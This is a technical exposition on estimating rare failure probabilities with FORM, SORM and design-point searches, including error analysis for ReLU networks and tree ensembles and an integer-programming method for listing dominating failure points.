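Once a search has found one failing point, the analyst can use bisection to locate the failure surface on the line between that point and the origin, without gradients. In the jump example, u = 0 is safe and u = 10 fails. The midpoint, 5, fails, so the boundary lies between 0 and 5. The next midpoint, 2.5, is safe, so the boundary lies between 2.5 and 5. After ten runs the interval is about 0.01 wide and contains the boundary at 3. The method uses only whether each run fails, so it works equally well at a kink, at a jump or at the edge of a plateau.

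Bisection is guaranteed to find a boundary on the ray, but it may not be the nearest one. Suppose the system fails between 3 and 4, is safe between 4 and 6, and fails again beyond 6. Bisection between 0 and 10 first tests 5, which is safe, so the search discards everything below 5 and converges to 6. Testing the ray at intervals of 0.5 first would take 20 runs and reveal the nearer failures.

Let r(a) be the distance to failure along the ray in direction a. The design point lies on the ray with the smallest r(a). This distance depends only on the failure set, so jumps and plateaus in g do not affect it. For the system that fails when both inputs reach 2, r is 4.00 at an angle of 30°, 3.11 at 40°, 2.83 at 45° and 3.11 at 50°. The kink does not hinder a search that repeatedly narrows the range of angles, which finds the minimum to within 1° after about 11 rays. At roughly 11 runs per ray, the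 search takes about 120 runs.

Random rays rarely hit the failure set when there are many inputs. The reliability software described in *FERUM 4.1 User's Guide* (Bourinet, 2010) sends out rays in all directions and looks for failures up to a default distance of 8. Bourinet notes that the method becomes less efficient as inputs are added. If the failure set is a half-space at distance 3, a random ray meets it within distance 8 38% of the time with two inputs, but only about once in 18,000 times with 100 inputs.

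Random runs with a larger spread are a better source of rays. Doubling every draw raises the failure rate of this half-space from 0.00135 to Φ(−1.5) = 0.067 for any number of inputs, so 200 runs give about 13 failures. But with 100 inputs, bisecting from a typical failure towards the origin gives a boundary point about 16 units out. The design point is only 3 units out, so the analyst still has to move along the boundary to reach it.

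One way to search without the gradient of g is to bisect along n slightly different rays from the origin, where n is the number of inputs, and fit a plane through the n boundary points. The next search direction is towards the point on that plane nearest the origin. This is the HL–RF step with the slope of the failure surface in place of the slope of g. With 20 inputs and ten runs per ray, each step takes about 200 runs, compared with about 20 to estimate the gradient of g by finite differences. If the nearby surface has corners, the fitted plane can also give a poor search direction.

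### Searching without derivatives

Derivative-free optimisers compare values of g over wider distances. *Test the design point with the Strong Maximum Test*, an example from the open-source library OpenTURNS, runs FORM with Cobyla, an optimiser that fits a linear function to g at n + 1 points and moves the points closer together as it converges. Cobyla also limits each step to a distance similar to the spacing between the points. In the jump example, it would not step from 0 to 10 unless the analyst had chosen a very wide initial spacing. But if all n + 1 points lie on a plateau, the fitted slope is still zero.

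Population searches keep many candidates at once. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António, 2023) analyses a genetic algorithm that stores each candidate as a direction and a distance from the origin. The algorithm moves each candidate along its direction until |g| is close to zero, and ranks candidates by distance. It then combines the directions of good candidates with those of others, and replaces the worst candidates with random ones. Once all the best candidates lie on the failure surface, it narrows the range of directions.

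They prove that the algorithm finds the design point with probability 1 as the number of generations grows, provided that the narrowed range still contains it. The analyst can't check this condition without already knowing the design point. The proof also relies on random replacements eventually producing the right string of bits, which for 10 inputs of 5 bits each happens about once in 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, attempts. The algorithm's earlier validation on 42 designs of composite shells with known reliability indices is better evidence that it works.

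The algorithm also assumes that g is continuous. At a jump, |g| never comes close to zero, so the candidate moves back and forth across it, and the algorithm penalises a direction that may lead to the nearest failure. Bisection on each ray would fix this. *Systems Reliability With Multiple Design Points Through Evolutionary Strategies* instead uses its second stage to run HL–RF from the approximate points found by a population search. That saves runs when g is smooth near the surface, but it again requires usable gradients.

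For simulators that run step by step, adaptive stress testing treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. An agent chooses the disturbances at each step, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, and learns which sequences lead to failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as finding the most probable sequence that ends in failure. The simulator only needs to return the probability of each step and whether the run has failed.

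If the disturbances are independent standard normal variables, the density of a sequence u is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2), so the most likely failing sequence is the design point. Vořechovský points out that with other distributions, the nonlinear change of variables may make the design point differ from the most likely failure under the original density. For example, if walking speed is uniform, all speeds have the same original density, but speeds near either end of the range lie farther from the origin in standard normal space.

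Flat regions also hinder the agent. The reward in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) penalizes runs that do not fail and can include a term that ranks those runs. For the car, this term could again be the smallest gap.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to look for the most likely near-collisions of aircraft with a prototype collision avoidance system, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it for maritime systems. The agent may still settle on a fairly likely failure and miss the most likely one. That failure is still useful, because any failing run at distance ‖u‖ proves that β is at most ‖u‖. Safe runs, however many, do not give a lower bound on β unless more is known about the system.

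### Starting from many points

All of these searches can end at a failure point that is only locally nearest, so Breitung advises starting from several points. In an example from Bourinet's guide, with g = 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)², the basic search finds a point at distance 2.91 and gives a failure probability of 0.00183, while the reference value is 0.00302. Adding the half-space for a second locally nearest point, at distance 3.09, raises the estimate to 0.0028.

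Systems tuned for reliability are especially likely to have several such points. According to *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the most reliable setting of a design with d dimensions is surrounded by d + 1 equally probable failure points. With fewer such points, the designer could move away from all of them at once. Training a controller to avoid failures may have a similar effect, although training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

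Suppose there are k such points and each start is equally likely to lead to any of them. Finding them all takes k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) starts on average, which is 5.5 for k = 3 and about 525 for k = 101. At 10 to 100 runs per search, 525 starts take roughly 5,000 to 50,000 runs, which is no longer small compared with the 74,000 runs that plain Monte Carlo takes at β = 3.

In practice, far fewer searches end at some failure points than at others. If 5% of starts lead to the nearest point, 60 starts have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But the analyst doesn't know this percentage, and ten searches that reach the same point may only show that most starts lead there. According to Vořechovský, the problem of multiple design points has not been satisfactorily solved even for FORM.

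### Checking the returned point

A point u* returned by any search should fail, and nearby points slightly closer to the origin should be safe. The analyst can check this by running the simulator at u*, at 0.99u* and at a few dozen points at distance 0.99‖u*‖ in slightly different directions. This check would reject (2, 0) in the kink example because that point is safe. It would also reject the boundary point at an angle of 30° and distance 4.00, because the point at 31° and distance 3.96 fails. In the jump example, it would reject u = 10 because u = 9.9 also fails.

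At a smooth design point, the gradient must also be parallel to u*, pointing back to the origin. Otherwise a small move along the failure surface would lead to a nearer failure. The analyst can measure this with the cosine

−∇g(u*)·u* / (‖∇g(u*)‖·‖u*‖),

which should be 1. FERUM, the software in Bourinet's guide, applies a test of this kind alongside one for closeness to the failure surface, with default tolerances of 0.001 for both.

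A correct point can have a low cosine if it lies at a corner. In the kink example, the correct point is (2, 2), where the gradient is (−1, 0) on one side of the kink and (0, −1) on the other, and both give a cosine of 0.71. Where failure requires crossing two smooth surfaces at once, u* should instead be a sum of positive multiples of their perpendiculars, as in (2, 2) = 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1).

At a jump the cosine is even less informative, because the gradient of g on the safe side need not be perpendicular to the failure surface. Suppose g = 5 − 0.5u₁ − u₂ for u₁ < 3 and g = −1 for u₁ ≥ 3. The design point is (3, 0), but the gradient just before it gives a cosine of 0.45, so only the pass-or-fail check is useful there.

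A point can pass both checks and still not be the nearest. For example, Breitung's system, which fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4, has its design point at (0, −4). With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), HL–RF goes from the origin to that point in one step. Doubling the second score gives g = min(5 − u₁, 8 + 2u₂), which has the same failures. But the smaller score at the origin is now 5 − u₁, so the search goes to (5, 0) and stays there.

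At (5, 0) the score is zero, slightly nearer points in similar directions are safe, and the cosine is exactly 1. FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 100 times as large. Both checks pass because they cover only the neighbourhood of the returned point, and the nearer failures are on a different side of the origin. Gerasimov and Vořechovský discuss another piecewise linear example, also from Breitung, in which a simple gradient search starting near the origin moves away from the nearest failure point and finds only a more distant one.

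OpenTURNS's *Strong Maximum Test* looks for failures far from u* by sampling random points on a sphere with a radius larger than β. In the library's example, a system with two inputs has β = 1.79. Failure points count as negligible if their density is below 15% of the density at u*, which means they lie more than 2.64 from the origin. The test samples a circle of radius 4.36. A half-space that begins 2.64 from the origin covers 29% of that circle, so at least one of 13 random points falls in it with a probability of about 99%.

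The test needs only pass-or-fail results, so jumps and plateaus do not affect it. But the number of points it needs grows very quickly with the number of inputs. At the same distances and confidence, it takes about 190 points with 10 inputs, 2,600 with 20 and 4 million with 50. The 99% confidence also holds only if the missed region is at least as wide as a half-space, because a narrow pocket or a corner is easier to miss. For a ReLU network or a tree ensemble of moderate size, an exact search through its pieces can rule out nearer failures altogether.

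## How wrong the first-order probability can be at the correct point

Suppose an exact search has found the correct design point u*, so β has no error. The analyst then knows that every input less than β from the origin is safe and that at least one input at distance β fails. The rest of the failure set can still have almost any shape, and P depends on that shape.

### The range of P for a given β

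All failures lie at distance β or more, so P cannot exceed the probability that a random input lies that far out:

P ≤ P(U₁² + … + Uₙ² ≥ β²) = P(χ²ₙ ≥ β²),

where χ²ₙ is the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of n squared standard normal variables. A system with g = β − ‖u‖ fails everywhere outside the ball of radius β and reaches this limit exactly. At the other extreme, the failure set may be a tiny region that touches the ball at one point, so the only general lower limit is P > 0.

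For β = 4, FORM gives Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for any number of inputs, while the upper limit rises quickly:

| Inputs n | Upper limit on P | Upper limit divided by the FORM value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²³ | 32,000 |

With 100 inputs, almost no runs fall inside a ball of radius 4, so knowing that the ball is safe rules out almost nothing.

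### Small networks with large errors

Large errors don't require strange functions. Take a system with 100 inputs that fails as soon as any input is 4 or more standard deviations from its mean:

g(u) = 4 − max(|u₁|, …, |u₁₀₀|).

About 400 ReLU units compute this exactly, because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u) and max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The safe set is a cube, and the centre of each of its 200 faces is a design point at distance 4. Each input stays within its limits with probability 1 − 2Φ(−4), so

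P = 1 − (1 − 2Φ(−4))¹⁰⁰ = 0.0063.

The FORM probability is too low by a factor of 199 because it covers only one of the 200 faces. Adding the probabilities of the half-spaces at all 200 points would give almost exactly the right answer, but the analyst would first have to find those points.

FORM errs in the other direction when failure requires several things to happen together. With ten inputs, let

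g(u) = c − min(u₁, …, u₁₀), where c = 4/√10 ≈ 1.265.

This takes about 30 units. The system fails only if all ten inputs reach 1.265, and the nearest such point is the corner (c, …, c), at distance c√10 = 4. A single input reaches c with probability 0.103, so

P = Φ(−c)¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Here the FORM value is about 237,000 times the true probability. Its half-space contains every run in which the ten inputs add up to at least 12.65, but in nearly all of those runs at least one input is below 1.265. At the two-input corner (2, 2) from the earlier examples, the FORM value is only 4.5 times the true probability.

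Even with two inputs, however, the overestimate has no upper limit. Four ReLU units can compute

g(u) = 4 − u₁ + k|u₂|, with k > 0.

The failure set is a wedge with its tip at the design point (4, 0), and a larger k makes it thinner. For k = 1, P is Φ(−2.83)² = 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, about a sixth of the FORM value. For large k, P is close to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶/k. At k = 1,000, P is 5.7 × 10⁻⁹, and the FORM value is more than 5,000 times too high. P approaches zero as k increases, while β remains 4.

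### Why the curvature correction does not help

The SORM correction works well on many smooth surfaces. *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2020) gives an example with β = 4 where the system fails if u₂ ≥ 4 + u₁². The curvature at the tip of this parabola is 2, so Breitung's factor, ∏(1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2), is (1 + 4·2)^(−1/2) = 1/3, and SORM gives 1.06 × 10⁻⁵. The exact probability is 1.015 × 10⁻⁵. The SORM estimate is therefore 4% too high, while the FORM estimate is about three times the exact value.

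However, Breitung explains in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that SORM uses only the first and second derivatives of g at the design point. On a face of the cube, as on any flat piece of a ReLU network, SORM's correction factor is 1, so it gives the same value as FORM. The other 199 faces don't affect any derivative at that point.

The curvature does not exist at a corner, but software may still return a number for it. Automatic differentiation of the wedge gives second derivatives of zero, so the factor is again 1. Finite differences with interval h give a second derivative of 2k/h across the tip. For k = 1 the factor becomes (1 + 8/h)^(−1/2), which is 0.33 for h = 1, 0.11 for h = 0.1 and 0.035 for h = 0.01. The correct factor is 0.17. The finite-difference factor depends on the h the analyst chooses and tends to zero as h shrinks.

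Breitung's formula can also fail on smooth surfaces. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) reports that the formula is less accurate for small to moderate β and that SORM expressions may contain singularities. The system that fails everywhere outside a ball has such a singularity. Its surface bends towards the origin with κ = −1/β in every direction, so each term 1 + βκ is zero and the factor is infinite.

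Researchers still disagree about SORM with many inputs. Valdebenito and colleagues showed in 2010 that the approximation gets worse as the number of inputs grows, and they concluded that FORM and SORM are inaccurate in high dimensions. Breitung accepts the loss of accuracy, but he says they infer from it that design points are irrelevant in high dimensions, and he rejects that inference. He thinks the results show only that better approximations are needed around those points. The cube is consistent with his argument, since its 200 design points together determine P almost exactly.

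### First-order formulas for several surfaces

A first-order method can handle a corner if it uses every surface that meets there. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) describes the standard formulas for systems with m components. A parallel system, like the corner, fails only if all its components fail, and a series system, like the cube, fails if any component does.

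For a parallel system, the analyst finds the joint design point, which is the nearest point where all components fail, and replaces each component's surface with its tangent plane there. Component i then fails if αᵢ·u ≥ βᵢ, where αᵢ is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane and βᵢ = αᵢ·u*. The m variables αᵢ·U are standard normal with correlations αᵢ·αⱼ. The estimate of P is the probability that αᵢ·U ≥ βᵢ for every i. This multinormal integral replaces Φ(−β).

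At the ten-input corner, the αᵢ are the coordinate axes, the correlations are zero and every βᵢ is c, so the integral is Φ(−c)¹⁰, which is exact. For a series system, the analyst linearises each component at its own design point and computes the probability that at least one threshold is reached. This is exact for the cube because its 200 components are flat.

These formulas assume that the analyst knows the components and that each has a smooth limit-state function near the point. An engineer may know the components of a bridge, but for a trained network the analyst must work out which linear pieces meet at u* and how they combine. If failure can occur through any of K combinations of components, the general formula adds and subtracts 2^K − 1 terms, or about a million for K = 20. Papaioannou and Straub note that the integral also becomes cumbersome with many components, so engineers often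 use bounds instead.

### The exponent is right in the limit

The best theoretical defence of FORM on ReLU networks comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. They consider a fixed piecewise linear function h with normal inputs and let the failure threshold γ rise, so that g(u) = γ − h(u). As γ increases, failures become rarer and β grows. They prove that

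−ln P / (β²/2) → 1.

The FORM value has the same limit, because Φ(−β) is close to exp(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)) when β is large. FORM therefore gives the correct exponent no matter how many kinks the network has.

The proof divides the failure set into finitely many polyhedra, one for each linear piece that contains failures. The probability of a polyhedron at distance b from the origin behaves like

C·exp(−b²/2)/(t₁·t₂·…·tₘ),

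with one term tᵢ for each flat surface that fixes the position of its nearest point. Each term either grows in proportion to γ or stays constant. The exponential changes so much faster than these terms that they disappear from the logarithmic limit, and only the distance of the nearest polyhedron remains.

The terms that disappear can make FORM badly wrong. The cube has 2n nearest points, each on one surface, so P approaches 2n times the FORM value. At the corner, n surfaces meet, and each contributes a term proportional to β. The FORM value has only one such term, so its overestimate grows like β^(n−1). The table follows the cube with 100 inputs and the corner with ten as the threshold rises:

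| β | FORM value | Cube: P divided by FORM | Cube: ln P divided by ln FORM | Corner: FORM divided by P | Corner: ln P divided by ln FORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 199 | 0.49 | 237,000 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 | 0.85 | 17 million | 1.48 |
| 16 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 200 | 0.96 | 3.8 billion | 1.17 |

Both ratios of logarithms approach 1, as the theorem requires, but the error for the cube stays the same and the error for the corner gets about 16,000 times worse. Estimates can therefore agree with the true probability in the exponent and still get worse without limit.

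A real system also has a fixed threshold. If the car must keep half a metre from the pedestrian and that gives β = 4, it doesn't help the analyst to know that the logarithm of the first-order probability would be more accurate at β = 16.

The theorem also requires that failures remain possible at every threshold, which excludes tree ensembles because their output has a maximum. In their experiments, which include forests, Bai and colleagues make failures rarer by shrinking the variance of the inputs instead of raising the threshold. They wanted to prove that the number of samples their importance sampling method needs grows at most like a power of γ. They could therefore neglect factors that are powers of γ, which matter a great deal when reporting P.

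Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies such exponents, has the same limitation. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) shows that for normal inputs, its first-order formula is the same as FORM and its second-order formula is the same as SORM. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (2020) notes that the error in the factor multiplying the first-order exponential cannot be controlled, and recommends the second-order formula. According to *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023), that formula amounts to replacing the failure set with one bounded by a paraboloid, fitted with the gradient and second derivatives at the nearest point. The paraboloid cannot be fitted this way at a corner, because those derivatives do not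 exist there, and on a flat face it is the tangent plane.

### How close trained classifiers come to a half-space

The first-order probability may be much more accurate for trained networks than for these examples. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the half-space formula on image classifiers by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a correctly classified image. In units of σ, this noise is standard normal, so β = d/σ, where d is the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

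For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest misclassified point. If the failure set were a half-space, P = 0.01 would give β = 2.33 and put that point at a distance d = 2.33σ. Most images came close to this distance, for several networks trained on the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and in that many dimensions β alone would have allowed almost any error rate. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the failure sets of these networks are often close to half-spaces near an image.

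The evidence is weaker for rare failures. An error rate of 1% is easy to measure by direct sampling, and small differences in distance affect the probability more when β is larger. If β is 10% larger than the half-space prediction, FORM underestimates P by a factor of about 2 at P = 0.01, but by a factor of about 6 at P = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The search may also have missed closer errors, so the measured distances are only upper limits.

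The network that deviated most from the prediction had been trained on adversarial examples. Its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate in noise would suggest, so FORM would underestimate that rate. Adversarial training had increased the distance to the nearest error more than it had increased the network's tolerance of noise. β may therefore overstate the improvement of a system whose training targets its nearest failures.

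Individual images can also deviate in the other direction. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of one picture for a miniature poodle. The search found such an error at distance 0.189, so β is at most 2.36 and the FORM value is at least 0.009, nine times the observed rate.

### Convexity gives a bound on one side

The direction of the FORM error is certain if either the failure set or the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (Wagner, Latz and colleagues, 2020) notes that P ≤ Φ(−β) if the failure set is convex. If the safe set is convex, then P ≥ Φ(−β). Neither result requires a smooth surface.

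To prove the upper bound, take any failure point v. If the failure set is convex, every point u* + t(v − u*) with 0 < t ≤ 1 also fails, so its distance from the origin is at least β:

β² + 2t·u*·(v − u*) + t²‖v − u*‖² ≥ β².

Subtracting β², dividing by t and letting t approach zero gives u*·(v − u*) ≥ 0. With a = u*/β, this means a·v ≥ β. Every failure point therefore lies in the FORM half-space, whose probability is Φ(−β).

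For the lower bound, suppose the safe set is convex but contains a point v inside the half-space, with a·v > β. Start at u* and move a small distance directly away from v, to w = u* − s(v − u*) with s > 0. Its squared distance from the origin is

‖w‖² = β² − 2s·u*·(v − u*) + s²‖v − u*‖².

Since u*·(v − u*) = β(a·v − β) is positive, w is closer to the origin than u* for small enough s, and is therefore safe. But u* lies on the segment between w and v, which are both safe, so convexity would make u* safe. This is a contradiction, because u* fails. Every point v with a·v > β therefore fails, so P is at least Φ(−β).

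The corner and the wedge have convex failure sets, so FORM overestimates P for them. The cube has a convex safe set, so FORM underestimates P for it. If both sets are convex, the failure set is a half-space and FORM is exact.

If g is the largest of several linear functions of u, the failure set is convex, and if g is the smallest of them, the safe set is convex. A deep network usually has neither form, but the analyst can still check the midpoints between pairs of failing inputs. One safe midpoint proves that the failure set isn't convex, but failing midpoints don't prove that it is, however many are checked. The midpoints must be computed in standard normal space, because the change of variables can bend straight lines.

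### When Φ(−β) is a good estimate

Without convexity, the analyst has to check both that the surface stays almost flat around u* and that other failures contribute little. Failures farther than r from the origin contribute at most P(χ²ₙ ≥ r²), so the search for other failures can stop where this limit is small enough. For β = 4, the limit falls below a tenth of the FORM value once r exceeds 5.0 with two inputs, 6.6 with ten and 13.3 with 100. With two inputs, the analyst need only search the narrow ring between distances 4 and 5. With 100 inputs, the region between 4 and 13.3 contains almost all ordinary runs, so searching it thoroughly is about as hard as the original problem.

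Breitung proposes comparing the failure set directly with the FORM half-space. Let q₁ be the probability that a random input from the half-space fails, and q₂ the probability that a random failure lies in the half-space. Both Φ(−β)·q₁ and P·q₂ equal the probability that an input fails and lies in the half-space, so

P = Φ(−β)·q₁/q₂.

The analyst can easily estimate q₁ by running the model on inputs drawn from the half-space. Each input is a standard normal draw with its component in the direction of u* replaced by −Φ⁻¹(V·Φ(−β)), where V is uniform between 0 and 1. If 90% of these inputs fail, P is at least 0.9·Φ(−β), whatever happens outside the half-space. At the ten-input corner, only about one in 237,000 would fail, and a thousand runs without a failure would show that the FORM value is far too high.

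Estimating q₂ is harder because it requires a random sample of failures. Breitung uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that stays inside the failure set. For the parabola, walks of 2,000 points gave estimates of P with a typical error of about 15%. In the cube, q₂ is 1/199, but a walk that starts on one face rarely crosses to another. The estimate of q₂ would therefore probably be 1, and the formula would return the FORM value unchanged.

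A theorem that Ford and colleagues use, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives an upper bound for a failure set of any shape. Let m be the median distance from a random run to its nearest failure. Then

P ≤ Φ(−m).

This bound has the same form as the FORM formula, but uses the distance from typical runs instead of from the origin. For the cube, m is 1.30 and the bound is 0.097, about 15 times the true probability. For the corner, m is about 4.95 and the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is far above the true value but about 80 times lower than the FORM value.

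Ford and colleagues estimated m by running a gradient search from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and found that five classifiers came close to the bound. However, such a search doesn't guarantee an upper bound on P, because it can miss the nearest failures. The estimate of m is then too large, and the bound computed from it may fall below P.

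## Listing every nearest failure point of a ReLU network or tree ensemble

The kinks of a ReLU network mislead gradient searches, but they also divide the input space into finitely many pieces on which g is linear. The failures within each piece form a polyhedron, and standard software can find its nearest point to the origin. Tree ensembles are even simpler, because they divide the input space into boxes on which g is constant. Finding the nearest failure in every piece would give β exactly and prove that no input closer to the origin fails.

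Even small networks can have too many pieces to check one at a time, but integer programming can rule out large groups at once. Bai and colleagues use it to find the design point and then enough further failure points to account for the whole failure set.

### Dominating points

Every failure point a has a half-space, the set of all v with a·v ≥ ‖a‖². Its boundary is the plane through a perpendicular to the line from the origin. In standard normal space, a set of failure points is a set of dominating points if it meets three conditions:

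- Every failure lies in the half-space of at least one point in the set.
- Each point in the set is the nearest failure to the origin within its own half-space.
- Removing any point would leave some failure outside all the remaining half-spaces.

A convex failure set has one dominating point, the design point, because the half-space that point defines contains every failure. A system that fails everywhere outside a ball has infinitely many dominating points.

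The earlier two-unit network, g = 3 − max(0, u₁) − max(0, u₂), has three such points. The half-space at the design point (1.5, 1.5) covers all failures with u₁ + u₂ ≥ 3. It misses failures such as (3.5, −1), which are covered by the half-space u₁ ≥ 3 at (3, 0), and their mirror images, which are covered by u₂ ≥ 3 at (0, 3). A gradient search would not stop at (3, 0), because moving along the failure surface towards (1.5, 1.5) reduces the distance to the origin. Restarting the search many times may therefore never find all three points.

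A complete set of r dominating points a₁, …, a_r gives an upper bound on P without any sampling. The half-spaces cover all failures, so

P ≤ Φ(−‖a₁‖) + … + Φ(−‖a_r‖) ≤ r·Φ(−β).

For the two-unit network, the first bound is 0.0197, the exact probability is 0.0180 and the FORM value is 0.0169. The second bound means that FORM can underestimate P by a factor of at most r, but there is no similar limit on overestimates. The ten-input corner has only one dominating point, yet its FORM value is 237,000 times too high.

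### Writing a network or forest as linear constraints

An integer program looks for the best values of some variables under linear constraints, where certain variables may only be 0 or 1. To encode a ReLU unit y = max(0, z), the analyst needs limits on its input, −A ≤ z ≤ B, and a binary variable s that records whether the unit is on. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ B·s, y ≤ z + A(1 − s).

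The two values of s correspond to the two cases of the ReLU. If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0.

Convolutions, average pooling and the weighted sums between units are already linear, but max pooling needs its own binary variables. For a classifier, Bai and colleagues compare the logits directly instead of encoding the softmax.

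A tree comparison u_i ≤ t also takes one binary variable s, equal to 1 if the comparison is true. If all inputs lie between −C and C, the constraints are

u_i ≤ t + 2C(1 − s), u_i > t − 2C·s.

Each leaf l of the tree has a variable q_l ≥ 0, and these variables add up to 1. Each comparison has a variable s that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. The q_l of the leaves on its "true" side add up to at most s, and those on its "false" side to at most 1 − s. These constraints make q_l equal 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for all others, so the tree's output is the sum of each leaf's value times its q_l. The output of a forest is a weighted average of such sums. The solver never uses the slope of g, so plateaus and jumps cause no trouble.

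The program then minimises ‖u‖² subject to these constraints and g(u) ≤ 0. Solvers usually start by letting every s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance to failure. They then fix one s, first at 0 and then at 1, solve both smaller problems, and discard any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to a failure already found. This procedure is called branch and bound. If the analyst stops it early, β lies between the lowest remaining bound and the distance to the nearest failure found. The searches described earlier could provide only the upper limit.

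The solver's speed depends largely on A and B. When z = 0, the true output of the unit is 0, but if s can take fractional values, the constraints allow y to be as large as AB/(A + B). That is 0.5 for A = B = 1 and 50 for A = B = 100, and looser constraints let the solver discard fewer branches. Grimstad and Andersson tested ways to tighten the bounds A and B. In an oil production problem with ten networks, the solver found no feasible solution within the practical time limit without tightening, but solved the problem to optimality with it.

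Normal inputs are unbounded, so the analyst has to choose limits. Restricting each of n inputs to the range from −8 to 8 leaves out a probability of at most 2nΦ(−8), or about 10⁻¹⁴ for ten inputs.

The input distribution also matters. If the original inputs x are normal, they are linear functions of u, so a ReLU network remains piecewise linear in u. A uniformly distributed walking speed is a curved function of u, so the analyst would have to approximate it with straight segments. Tree ensembles with independent inputs avoid this problem, because x ≤ t becomes u ≤ Φ⁻¹(F(t)). For inputs drawn from a mixture of normal distributions, Bai and colleagues run the search once for each component of the mixture.

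### The sequential search

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the failure point nearest the origin, a₁, which is the design point.
2. Add the constraint a₁·u < ‖a₁‖², which excludes its half-space, and find the nearest remaining failure, a₂.
3. Continue until the solver proves that no failures remain.
4. Draw samples from an equal mixture of r standard normal densities centred on a₁, …, a_r, and weight each failing sample by

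w(u) = r / [exp(a₁·u − ‖a₁‖²/2) + … + exp(a_r·u − ‖a_r‖²/2)].

In practice, the strict inequality in step 2 needs a small margin. Without one, the solver could return the same point again.

The search always ends because each step eliminates all the remaining failures in at least one linear piece. The remaining failures in a piece form a convex set, so if the new point is the nearest in that set, its half-space contains the whole set. So there are at most as many dominating points as pieces that contain failures.

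In the cube example, g = 4 − max(|u₁|, …, |u₁₀₀|), all 200 face centres are at distance 4, so the solver may return any of them first, say (4, 0, …, 0). The new constraint u₁ < 4 excludes that face and leaves the other 199. After 200 steps, every input must lie strictly between −4 and 4, where no failures occur, so the 201st problem has no solution. For a cube with n inputs, the algorithm returns 2n points.

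Sampling from the mixture then takes about 450 runs for a 10% relative error, compared with about 16,000 for plain Monte Carlo. That saving does not justify solving 201 integer programs, since 16,000 runs of a network this small take almost no time. If the faces are at distance 8 instead, P is 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, and the mixture needs about 930 runs while plain Monte Carlo would need 8 × 10¹⁴.

The points come out in order of increasing distance, so an unfinished search is still useful. Suppose the analyst has found k points and the solver has proved that all remaining failures are at least d from the origin. Then

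P ≤ Φ(−‖a₁‖) + … + Φ(−‖a_k‖) + P(χ²ₙ ≥ d²).

As before, the last term becomes negligible at a much shorter distance with ten inputs than with 100.

### What the efficiency theorem promises

Bai and colleagues prove that the method remains efficient as failures become rarer. Their Theorem 4.2 uses the same setting as their result about the exponent of P, where g = γ − h, h is piecewise linear and the threshold γ rises. Let Z be the result of one run, which equals the weight w if the run fails and zero otherwise, and has mean P. Then E[Z²]/P² grows at most polynomially in γ. The number of runs needed for a given relative error therefore also grows at most polynomially, whereas for plain Monte Carlo it grows exponentially.

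The half-spaces are what make the proof work. Any failure v lies in the half-space of some aᵢ, so aᵢ·v ≥ ‖aᵢ‖². Keeping only the i-th term in the denominator of w gives

w(v) ≤ r·exp(‖aᵢ‖²/2 − aᵢ·v) ≤ r·exp(−‖aᵢ‖²/2) ≤ r·exp(−β²/2).

No failing run can have a larger weight than this. Since E[Z²] equals the average of w over failures in the original distribution, multiplied by P, it follows that

E[Z²]/P² ≤ r·exp(−β²/2)/P.

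The earlier result about the exponent of P completes the argument, because P can be smaller than exp(−β²/2) only by a factor that grows no faster than a power of γ, and r cannot exceed the number of linear pieces.

For the cube, the largest possible weight is 0.067. If the analyst centred all the samples on (4, 0, …, 0), a failure at (−4, 0, …, 0) would have a weight of 2.6 × 10¹⁰. The limit on the weights also holds for forests, although the theorem does not.

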